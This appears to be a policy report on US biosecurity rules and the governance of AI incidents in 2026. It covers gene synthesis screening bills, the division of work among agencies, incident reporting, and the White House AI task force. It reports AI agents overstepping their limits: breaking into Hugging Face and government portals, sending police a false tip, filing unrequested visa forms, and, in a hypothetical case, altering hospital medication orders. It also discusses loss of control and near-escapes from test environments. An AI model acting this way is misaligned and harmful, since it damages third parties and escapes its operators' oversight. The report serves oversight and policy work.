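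Two bipartisan bills are before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and it would also set up a NIST program for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of federal biosecurity powers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), is waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will expire and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the two bills merged and passed early in the next Congress.

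NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers, no matter who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. Unlike the November policy, a law would also stay in force after a change of president.

Existing law might already allow some regulation of gene synthesis. HHS and the Agriculture Department regulate laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins under 42 U.S.C. 262a and 7 U.S.C. 8401. ARI asked Congress to state clearly that these or similar laws also cover gene synthesis, including benchtop machines. Without such a statement, a supplier could argue in court that the power to regulate dangerous organisms doesn't extend to a machine that mostly makes harmless DNA.

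Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which offer one way to judge any future law. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, then

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of all suppliers would do the job properly. The share of orders could be much higher if the biggest companies were among them. Monrad and colleagues also want screening to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and want public information to leave an attacker unsure which suppliers are lax. NIST could respect that last goal by publishing overall test results without naming the companies that failed.

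### How the agencies divide the work

| Body | Its part in reducing biological risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House science office (OSTP) | Wrote the 2024 framework; had the job of revising it | Relies on other agencies to enforce its policies |
| HHS preparedness office (ASPR) | Guidance for suppliers and buyers; readiness for outbreaks | The guidance is advice |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Disease surveillance; oversight of laboratories with listed human pathogens and toxins | Its laboratory powers depend on the list |
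| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Sets and enforces conditions on medical research grants | No hold over laboratories it doesn't fund |
| Agriculture | Oversight of listed crop and livestock pathogens | Its laboratory powers depend on the list |
| Homeland Security | Threat assessment; inspection at the border | No general power over suppliers or AI developers |
| NIST | Screening standards, the sequence list and tests of screening software | Depends on funding |
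| NIST testing center | Tests of what AI models can do in biology | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| FBI | Receives reports of flagged orders and investigates | Usually learns of a danger only after someone else has noticed it |

Health agencies have most of the biological expertise and most of the existing rules. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also covers people who pass genetic material on to someone else, and says they should check the recipient and keep a record. Suppliers can't check these later recipients because they deal only with their own customers. But the guidance is voluntary, so nobody has to keep those records unless another rule requires it.

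Homeland Security's main contribution on AI was a 2024 report to the president, required by Biden's order, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department warned that AI could lower the barriers to such attacks for people at every level of skill. It also found that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with AI, could make dangerous outcomes more likely. The report was useful mainly because it considered AI and biological and chemical security together, but it gave the department no new power to fix problems in either.

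The department's border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Tubes of laboratory-made DNA look much like any others, so an agent without a test has to guess what they contain. The article argues that past seizures resulted more from luck than from planning.

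A bill from September 2026 would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure. Another from the same month would put CISA in charge of protecting genetic data systems, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. Both deal with the theft and sabotage of American biotechnology rather than the sale of dangerous material. CISA would have to take on its new work while losing staff.

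### Duties that no agency holds

The best-known gap is that suppliers of genetic material have no federal duty to screen private orders. Congress already has draft legislation that would require them to do so.

No agency has a standing duty to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Private groups ran and funded the 2025 study, and the NIST testing center's agreements allow it to study biological risks but don't require a trial for each new generation of models. HHS has the laboratories and the NIST center has access to the models, so a joint program would make sense. To be useful, it would need to include trained biologists as well as novices, and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. It would cost more than testing with written questions, but officials could use it to check whether results on those questions predict results in the laboratory.

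There is also no public procedure for passing results from AI testing to the people who maintain DNA screening. If the NIST testing center found that a model could design sequences that current screening software doesn't recognize, the NIST scientists responsible for the list and the screening companies would need to know quickly. Sharing results with those scientists should be easy because they work for the same agency, but the center's work is partly classified, so someone has to decide in advance what it may share and with whom.

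Alstott wanted customer checks at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote clients. As NTI describes it, the November policy places duties on suppliers of genetic material, makers of benchtop machines and the researchers who buy from them. As automation improves, cloud laboratories could supply the practical skill that most of Hong's participants lacked, so officials should decide who oversees them before they become common.

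Congress is still looking for other gaps. Mondaq's *House Bill Seeks Information On Federal Biotechnology Research And Security* reports that on September 9 two Republican chairmen on the House Science Committee, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, wrote to the heads of NIH, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, asking each agency to identify significant gaps and any new legal powers it needed. The review in Cotton's bill would go beyond these three agencies to cover all federal biosecurity powers, and the bill would require the executive branch to start acting on the results.

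Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. That spending would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, whether or not anyone correctly predicts how much the next AI model will help an attacker.

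## Learning of incidents and responding to them

Testing and screening won't prevent every failure, so officials also need to hear quickly when an AI system causes harm or does something its operator didn't allow. In 2026 they mostly heard from the companies whose agents were responsible, often weeks or months late. The White House has called reporting an obligation, but as of early December it had not published a binding rule or named a penalty for failing to report.

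### How the news got out

The July attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI's agents broke in between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's August technical report says the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. For four days, no one in government who read Hugging Face's announcement could have known which developer to call.

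Developers disclosed most of the other known cases themselves. Anadolu Agency reported on July 30 that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. Some companies came forward only after independent researchers found the problem, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes.

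On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. The company published its own account the next day without naming the systems affected.

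| Incident | How the news got out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16 | 3 days after the attack ended |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, July 18 | Anthropic told the police in early October | About 11 weeks |
| An Anthropic model files one visa form in May and 19 in August | Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 | At least 130 days for the first form, 38 to 68 days for the rest |
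| OpenAI's agents enter Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI told Australia | 84 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | Google confirmed it | About four months |

The figures for Australia and Google come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He points out that organizations typically keep computer logs for 90 days. Under that practice, Australian investigators would have had about six days left to save records from the day of the breach, and records from May would have been gone by the time the State Department heard about the first visa form.

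Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. The TechRadar article estimates that the true number is probably over 80, but it doesn't list the cases, and its author's company sells security services. The lower figure is safer to use, though it counts only what companies chose to disclose.

Much of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, then told the police within days. It found the visa applications in late September, according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the State Department would have learned of the applications perhaps a week or two sooner, after a delay of more than four months for the first form.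 Deadlines will help, but developers also have to review their agents' actions much sooner.

### Duties that fall on the victim

Federal civilian agencies already have to report to CISA security incidents on their systems, including systems that contractors run for them. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. The guidelines count violations of acceptable use policies as incidents, so the false visa forms might qualify even though nobody broke into anything. However, the State Department couldn't report the event because it didn't know about it.

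For private companies, the main law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It covers operators of services that the country depends on, such as hospitals and power companies. CISA has proposed that they report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, according to the security site Tech Jacks Solutions. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, has asked the White House to narrow the law. It complains that the law creates too much paperwork, according to Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape*. That is a fair concern for a small utility, where the person filling in the form may also be trying to restore the water supply.

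The 2022 law also fits poorly when an AI agent causes the incident, because it places the reporting duty on the organization that was attacked. If an agent got into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report within three days, but the agent's developer, which may have a complete record of its actions, would have no matching duty to explain them. The law would also not cover harm that involves no intrusion, such as an agent sending a false tip to the police.

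Congress is considering rules that would require AI developers to report incidents. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also cover developers that don't sell to the military.

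### What the October practices count as an incident

On October 16, 2026, the NIST testing center, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies grouped the practices into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The fullest public summary is National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

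The agencies' most useful contribution is to define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the measures that keep people in charge of it. The limits can be implicit. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer adds that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

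"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They also distinguish the AI system's role in the two kinds of event. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both. Applied to some real and invented cases, the definitions give these results:

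| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A model sends police a tip that nobody asked it to send | Yes | Probably not |
| A criminal gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to enter a bank's network | No | Yes |
| A safeguard stops an agent just before it leaves its test environment | Near-miss | Probably not |

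Distinguishing between a model that ignores its limits and one that obeys the wrong person is useful after an incident, because a company fixes the two problems differently. It is less useful in the first few hours, when it may be unclear whether an adversary was involved. Waiting to find out would delay the report, so it would be safer for the company to report first and classify the incident later.

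The word "significant" also leaves a lot to the company's judgment. One developer might regard 20 unprocessed visa forms as an embarrassment and another might call them an incident. The near-miss category helps with events that fell short of being incidents, but a company that wants to keep a minor breach quiet can still decide that it wasn't significant.

Three of the ten practices concern notification. A developer should tell everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including organizations that the agent only passed through, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement, it should voluntarily tell the NIST testing center and NSA's AI security center what the agent did without permission and why. It should also share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", which is vague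 enough to let a developer delay.

National Law Review still expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. A developer that took three months to warn a victim would then have to explain why it had ignored federal advice. But victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and only if they learn of the incident.

The agencies wrote mainly for developers, although they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The TechRadar article points out that none of the known victims was training or testing an agent when it was affected. A developer who follows the practices would therefore call the hospital, but the practices don't cover what the hospital should do next.

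NIST plans to fill some of that gap by revising its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cyber incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would help most with cases like those of 2026, but NIST hasn't committed to writing it. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), came almost 13 years after the previous one, from August 2012, and the next revision needs to come much sooner than that.

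### Is reporting now compulsory?

When the White House formed its AI task force in early October, it planned to review how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Clayton's office emphasized voluntary standards over mandatory restrictions, according to Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The tone changed within a week, after Anthropic's disclosures. On October 9 the task force declared that notification and repair were a national security obligation. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24.

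The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, Aydogan reports. Later events suggest that officials themselves didn't think it had already made reporting mandatory. On October 15 the task force adopted its charter and assigned Emil Michael of the Pentagon to design a reporting process, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Two days later Clayton cited the visa forms as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

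On November 12, Michael was still describing progress on national reporting standards. CNA's list of the milestones that the White House announced for its Accord on December 3 includes no deadline for reporting an incident.

The White House has demanded reports without creating a legal duty to file them. A developer may well comply, having seen the administration use export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. But no published rule specifies which events to report, how quickly or in what form. This is hardest on a new company that wants to cooperate, because it has no contacts at the White House to ask.

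Officials could require some reporting without waiting for Congress by reviving the Defense Production Act survey that Commerce sent to developers in 2024. Each quarter, Commerce could ask every developer to list its incidents and near-misses. A quarterly survey would be far too slow for an emergency, and companies might challenge it in court, but officials would at least have a count that didn't depend on news reports.

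### Safe harbor, lawsuits and investigations

A good incident report explains what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards didn't work. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know the same things. A safe harbor, which Alstott recommended in 2023, gives a company some legal protection in return for reporting.

Suppose that a company thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will trace an incident to it. If they do, fines and lawsuits will cost it $50 million. Reporting the incident voluntarily will cost $15 million. Staying quiet has an expected cost of

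0.2 × $50 million = $10 million,

so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. A safe harbor that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would reverse the decision. So would doubling the penalty for hiding an incident, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $20 million. Congress could do both.

The administration has moved between the two approaches. In October Clayton said of companies whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Eastland (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that relying on legal liability in this way would lead to fights over who pays. By November 12 the task force was asking agencies to be more lenient with companies.

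Accounts differ on which companies the White House task force meant to receive liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official and reports a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. According to CNA, the administration's own statement concerned operators of critical infrastructure. The evidence is therefore stronger that the relief was meant for victims of cyberattacks.

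Relief for victims would encourage a hospital to ask for help without worrying that a regulator will punish it for weak security, while relief for developers would protect the company whose agent got into the hospital's systems. A White House recommendation doesn't change the law in either case, so an injured patient could still sue.

Investigators are also looking at the same events. Reuters reported on September 30 that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that month, Hawley had opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the task force's leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He therefore helps run both a body that seeks candid reports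 and an agency that might use them in a case.

The Justice Department's new AI task force adds to the uncertainty. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and be the department's main contact with the White House task force. A developer's lawyers will want to know whether a report to Michael will reach prosecutors. National Law Review already advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible for the company, but it may keep the most useful analysis from reaching the government.

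These investigations are also valuable because Hawley and the FTC can ask whether a company was careless, while a confidential reporting system mainly helps other companies avoid the same mistake. A possible compromise would bar agencies and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them obtain the original logs and interview witnesses. The protection would apply only to companies that reported promptly and warned their victims. A careless developer would still have to pay for the damage, but reporting the incident wouldn't make the case against it easier to prove.

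The nearest existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies monitor their networks for threats and legally protects them when they share what they find. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan* says the law covers information such as signs of an attack and defensive tactics. A developer's admission that its agent filed false forms doesn't fit easily in that category. The law had been due to lapse in September 2025, and as of mid-November it was due to expire in December 2026.

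Executive Order 14409 gave Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. If an AI agent entered a hospital's computer systems through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the clearinghouse could help other hospitals fix that flaw. The order doesn't direct it to collect reports of AI incidents or protect companies that submit them, and some incidents, such as a false police tip, involve no software flaw to repair.

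### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose hospital staff notice at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that something is changing medication orders. They trace the changes to an AI agent that nobody on duty recognizes, and there is no ransom demand.

The federal plan for a serious cyberattack is the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which CISA began revising in 2023. It divides the federal work among agencies that are supposed to act at the same time. The FBI investigates who is responsible, CISA helps the victim protect its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collects what the intelligence agencies know. HHS is the lead agency for the health sector. A hospital that is attacked runs its own response and can call either the FBI or CISA.

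The FBI would preserve evidence and try to identify the attacker. If a criminal had sent the agent, this would be familiar work, and Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. If the agent had instead strayed from a developer's test, there might be nobody to prosecute, because many criminal laws require intent. The FBI would most need to reach someone at the developer who could stop the agent at any hour.

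The FBI might not know which developer to call. Someone could have downloaded an open-weight model, set an agent running on rented computers and lost track of it. The model's developer would have no control over that copy, so the FBI would have to find the cloud company that owned the computers. If they were abroad, it might also need a foreign government's help.

The agent might also belong to one of the hospital's suppliers, such as a patient-scheduling company. It would then have had permission to be in the network, even if it had no permission to change medication orders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May wanted contracts to specify when a vendor must notify its customers and what it must do. In this case, a telephone number in the supplier's contract could help the hospital more than an FBI investigation.

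CISA would help the hospital find the affected systems and warn other hospitals. Its staff would need to know what the agent could do and which services it was connected to. The workshop participants said that isolating one computer may not be enough when an agent has access to several services. They also warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. CISA would therefore depend on the developer's records. Its recent staff cuts would make the work harder.

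The intelligence director's office could help a lot if a foreign government had sent the agent. It could tell the FBI whether the same group had attacked other hospitals and what the group was likely to do next. If the agent came from an American company's test, the intelligence agencies would probably know very little, because the law tightly limits what they can collect about Americans.

HHS would have to think about patients. It could help the hospital find medicines or move people to other hospitals without knowing who owned the agent. If the agent had accessed patients' records, the hospital would also have to follow federal health privacy rules, which require it to notify patients and HHS within 60 days when a breach affects at least 500 people.

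Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organizations may shut down too much when they can't tell how far an incident has spread. A hospital that uses AI to read scans or monitor patients could hurt people by switching off all its AI systems. HHS would be the natural agency to decide in advance which systems a hospital should keep running, with help from the NIST testing center, which didn't exist when officials wrote the 2016 plan.

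Speed is a further problem. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take

72 × 3,600 ÷ 10 = 25,920 actions

before a 72-hour reporting deadline expired. The agencies might also treat the case as a local matter for too long. Under the plan, they form a joint coordination group for a "significant" incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. One hospital with some altered orders might not qualify, even if copies of the same agent were already in 40 others.

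The plan would work better if it gave the agent's developer or operator a defined role. At present, the main private participant is the victim. Under the October practices, developers should give timelines and transcripts to a victim's security staff, which is what this hospital would need. But a developer can decline, and an unknown operator won't have read the practices. Officials could start by asking each large developer and cloud company for a contact who answers at any hour and has the authority to stop an agent.

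### Exercises and plans for larger emergencies

CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to practice sharing information and look for weaknesses in their procedures. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with incidents that threatened an AI system, another system it enabled or created, or the information stored on either. That definition suits an attack on a company's chatbot but fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because there the AI agents were functioning and the damage was to someone else's network.

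The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for building AI into existing incident response plans so that a failure does less damage to critical services. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes this instruction in introducing the NIST workshop of May 14, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry and research. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-playing exercise about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Its slides list unauthorized decisions and user error as well as deliberate attacks, which is a better starting point than CISA's 2024 definition. An exercise like this can reveal confusion about who makes a decision, but it can't test whether the right person will answer the phone at night.

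To prepare for much larger emergencies, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The act requires Homeland Security and its emergency management agency, FEMA, to assess threats that could seriously set back civilization, including deliberate and accidental threats from new technology. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal response plans and test it in an exercise. RAND published the first assessment in 2024 and included AI alongside threats such as nuclear war and severe pandemics.

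This law avoids some of the assumptions in the cyber plan. FEMA can deliver water or restore communications without knowing who caused a disaster or whether it was deliberate. But disaster planners usually expect the cause to end, as a hurricane does. An AI agent might keep disrupting a power grid while crews tried to repair it. FEMA would then need technical help to stop the agent as well as supplies for the people affected.

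*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It argues that emergency protocols could reduce the damage if such a failure spread through essential services.

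Their definition describes something far more serious than most of the control incidents of 2026. The incident involving 20 visa forms, for example, did not require FEMA. Officials need a rule for deciding when an incident becomes an emergency, and the most practical test may be whether the operator can still shut the agent down. If the operator can, the developer and the victims can probably manage with help from CISA. If the operator can't, or nobody can find the operator, the government should respond as if the damage will grow, even if it is still small.

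A new House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response body, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess what caused an incident, according to Lau and colleagues. This could help Congress write better laws afterwards. But a caucus can't order anyone to stop an AI agent, and its calls would reach companies and agencies when they were busiest.

Officials could run a more demanding exercise at little cost by staging the hospital case without warning on a weekend, leaving the agent's owner out of the briefing, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can shut the agent down.

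## Deciding who leads across security, health and technology agencies

In 2023 Senator Romney said he would start by giving one person responsibility for all the threats. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has come closest to that role since October 4, 2026, when President Trump chose him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. However, no law gives the task force power over other agencies, and the White House set it up for only 120 days. Its agenda includes biological threats, but no health official is known to be a member.

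### What coordination has to achieve

Agencies need a way to share findings, including secret ones. Suppose NSA discovers that a model can break into a common type of laboratory freezer, and HHS funds hundreds of laboratories that use it. Most HHS staff couldn't read NSA's report because it would be secret. Intelligence agencies often write a second, less secret version of a finding, called a tearline, which leaves out how they learned it. Here the tearline might name the freezer and explain how to protect it without describing the attack. NSA would still need to know which office at HHS should receive the tearline.

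Developers need one contact. If five developers each deal separately with six agencies, they have to maintain

5 × 6 = 30 relationships,

each with its own forms and confidentiality terms. If everyone goes through one office, 5 + 6 = 11 are enough. That office can become a bottleneck, so it should pass urgent reports to the other agencies immediately instead of analyzing them first.

Agencies can also disagree about how to respond to the same test results. NSA might want a developer to hold a model back until banks have repaired their software, while the Commerce Department worries that customers will turn to a Chinese rival. In national security policy, such disputes usually go from staff to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet secretaries and then to the president. If each of the first three levels took a week, 21 of the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would be gone before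 the president heard about the dispute. A useful rule would name who decides, set a deadline and specify what happens if nobody decides in time. Under the current voluntary system, the company can release the model if the government hasn't reached a decision.

### Arrangements before October 2026

Biden's October 2023 order created a White House AI Council, chaired by the deputy chief of staff for policy. Its members included most of the cabinet, including the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A council like this can put pressure on a slow department because its chair works directly for the president. But more than two dozen senior officials can't meet often enough to study the results of model tests. The council also lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

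The order had also told the Office of Management and Budget to convene a less prominent group, the Chief AI Officer Council, made up of the officials in charge of AI at each agency. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* reports that the Trump administration kept the council but no longer publishes its members' names. HHS has a seat on the council, which deals with how agencies use AI in their own work and so isn't the place to judge whether a model is dangerous. Its survival suggests that a routine administrative group can outlast a change of president more easily than one closely tied to a president's agenda.

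In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum on AI made the NIST testing center the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary testing. NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department would run classified tests for nuclear risks. If any agency found that a model could seriously threaten public safety, the center would tell the developer. The memorandum also created a coordination group of chief AI officers from the defense and intelligence agencies and several other departments, but not HHS.

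The following month, the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the testing center leads. The founding members came from the Defense Department, including NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and NIH, which is part of HHS. They agreed to develop tests and assess risks together in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. The taskforce is the best design so far for sharing expertise, because a weapons physicist and a virologist can work on the same model. But its members are mostly technical specialists, and they can't settle disputes between their departments' leaders.

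The testing center kept its role as industry's main contact when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Under its new instructions, the center was to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as the center's expected partners, but again not HHS.

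Executive Order 14409 moved much of the work on hacking to Treasury, NSA and CISA in June 2026, and gave NIST only a consulting role. The new arrangement makes good use of NSA's classified knowledge. But three departments share the job of building one framework, and only the president outranks all three of their leaders. A national security memorandum followed within days. Its section on AI threats names security officials but leaves out the testing center, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Biden's memorandum had made the center the main contact for developers only 20 months earlier.

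### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force five days after AI executives signed the White House Accord. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, had become intelligence director only that summer. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, citing the Journal, reports that an unnamed senior White House official called him effectively the administration's new AI czar. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton said that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

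His three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A list relayed by Interfax-Ukraine includes Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She would then be a member of the task force as well as one of the two people, with Trump, who receive its findings. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

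The White House had released few details when the first reports appeared, so most of what the public knows about the charter comes from journalists. They report that it covers finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The task force must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of overregulation. Yeni Safak reports that it will also look at existing laws and possible steps for Congress.

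The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted the charter. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it divided the work as follows.

| Work | Leader |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response, including early warnings from developers | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Putting the White House Accord into effect | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
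| Study of AI risks | Sacks |

Some of these choices fit the leaders' jobs better than others. Ferguson's agency already investigates companies, but Kupor's manages federal employees and has no particular knowledge of power stations or water systems. His committee will therefore depend heavily on CISA and the departments that work with each industry.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, will carry out the risk study. Stan describes three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and uses of AI that could do good or harm; and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the problem of agents that exceed their instructions. The study could be the task force's most useful product, because none of the task force's leaders is a biologist or an AI researcher.

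Clayton's choice of Sacks to lead the study makes its independence harder to judge. Sacks had already warned about the costs of testing, and his call to Trump in May helped stop the first version of Executive Order 14409. He knows the companies well and may be right about some of the costs. But readers of the study will want to know who wrote each part, what evidence they used and which members disagreed.

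The task force's 120-day report is probably due on February 12, 2027. Stan reports that the period began when the task force adopted its charter, and a White House summary said that the October 15 meeting formally established the group for 120 days. If the count instead starts from Trump's announcement on October 4, the report is due on February 1. Both dates fall after the companies' January 31 deadline for minimum standards under the Accord, so if the task force finds those standards too weak, it will have to ask companies to change rules they have just agreed to.

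The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve deal with risk. Both can inspect and penalize companies, which encourages companies to take the dialogue seriously. The task force can't do either because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing.

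Kupor told the same network on October 12 that the government would not just wait for companies to report on their safety work, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify the results. Verification would require people who can test a model, and the government's testers work for NIST, NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The published member lists include Hegseth, whose department contains NSA, but not the secretary of Commerce, whose department contains NIST, or the secretary of Energy.

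Developers still don't have a single contact. A company with a new model might now deal with the testing center about tests, the NSA about whether the model counts as covered, Clayton and Cairncross about the Accord, Michael about an incident and the Justice Department about a crime. Clayton could fix part of this quickly by publishing one address and making his staff responsible for forwarding each message to the right office.

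### The missing health officials

None of the published lists of leaders, members and outside participants includes anyone from HHS, NIH or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hindustan Times reports that the task force will coordinate with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC. The lists come from press reports and may be incomplete, and Ferguson's committee will also include "various agencies" that the White House has not identified, so a health official may be involved at a lower level.

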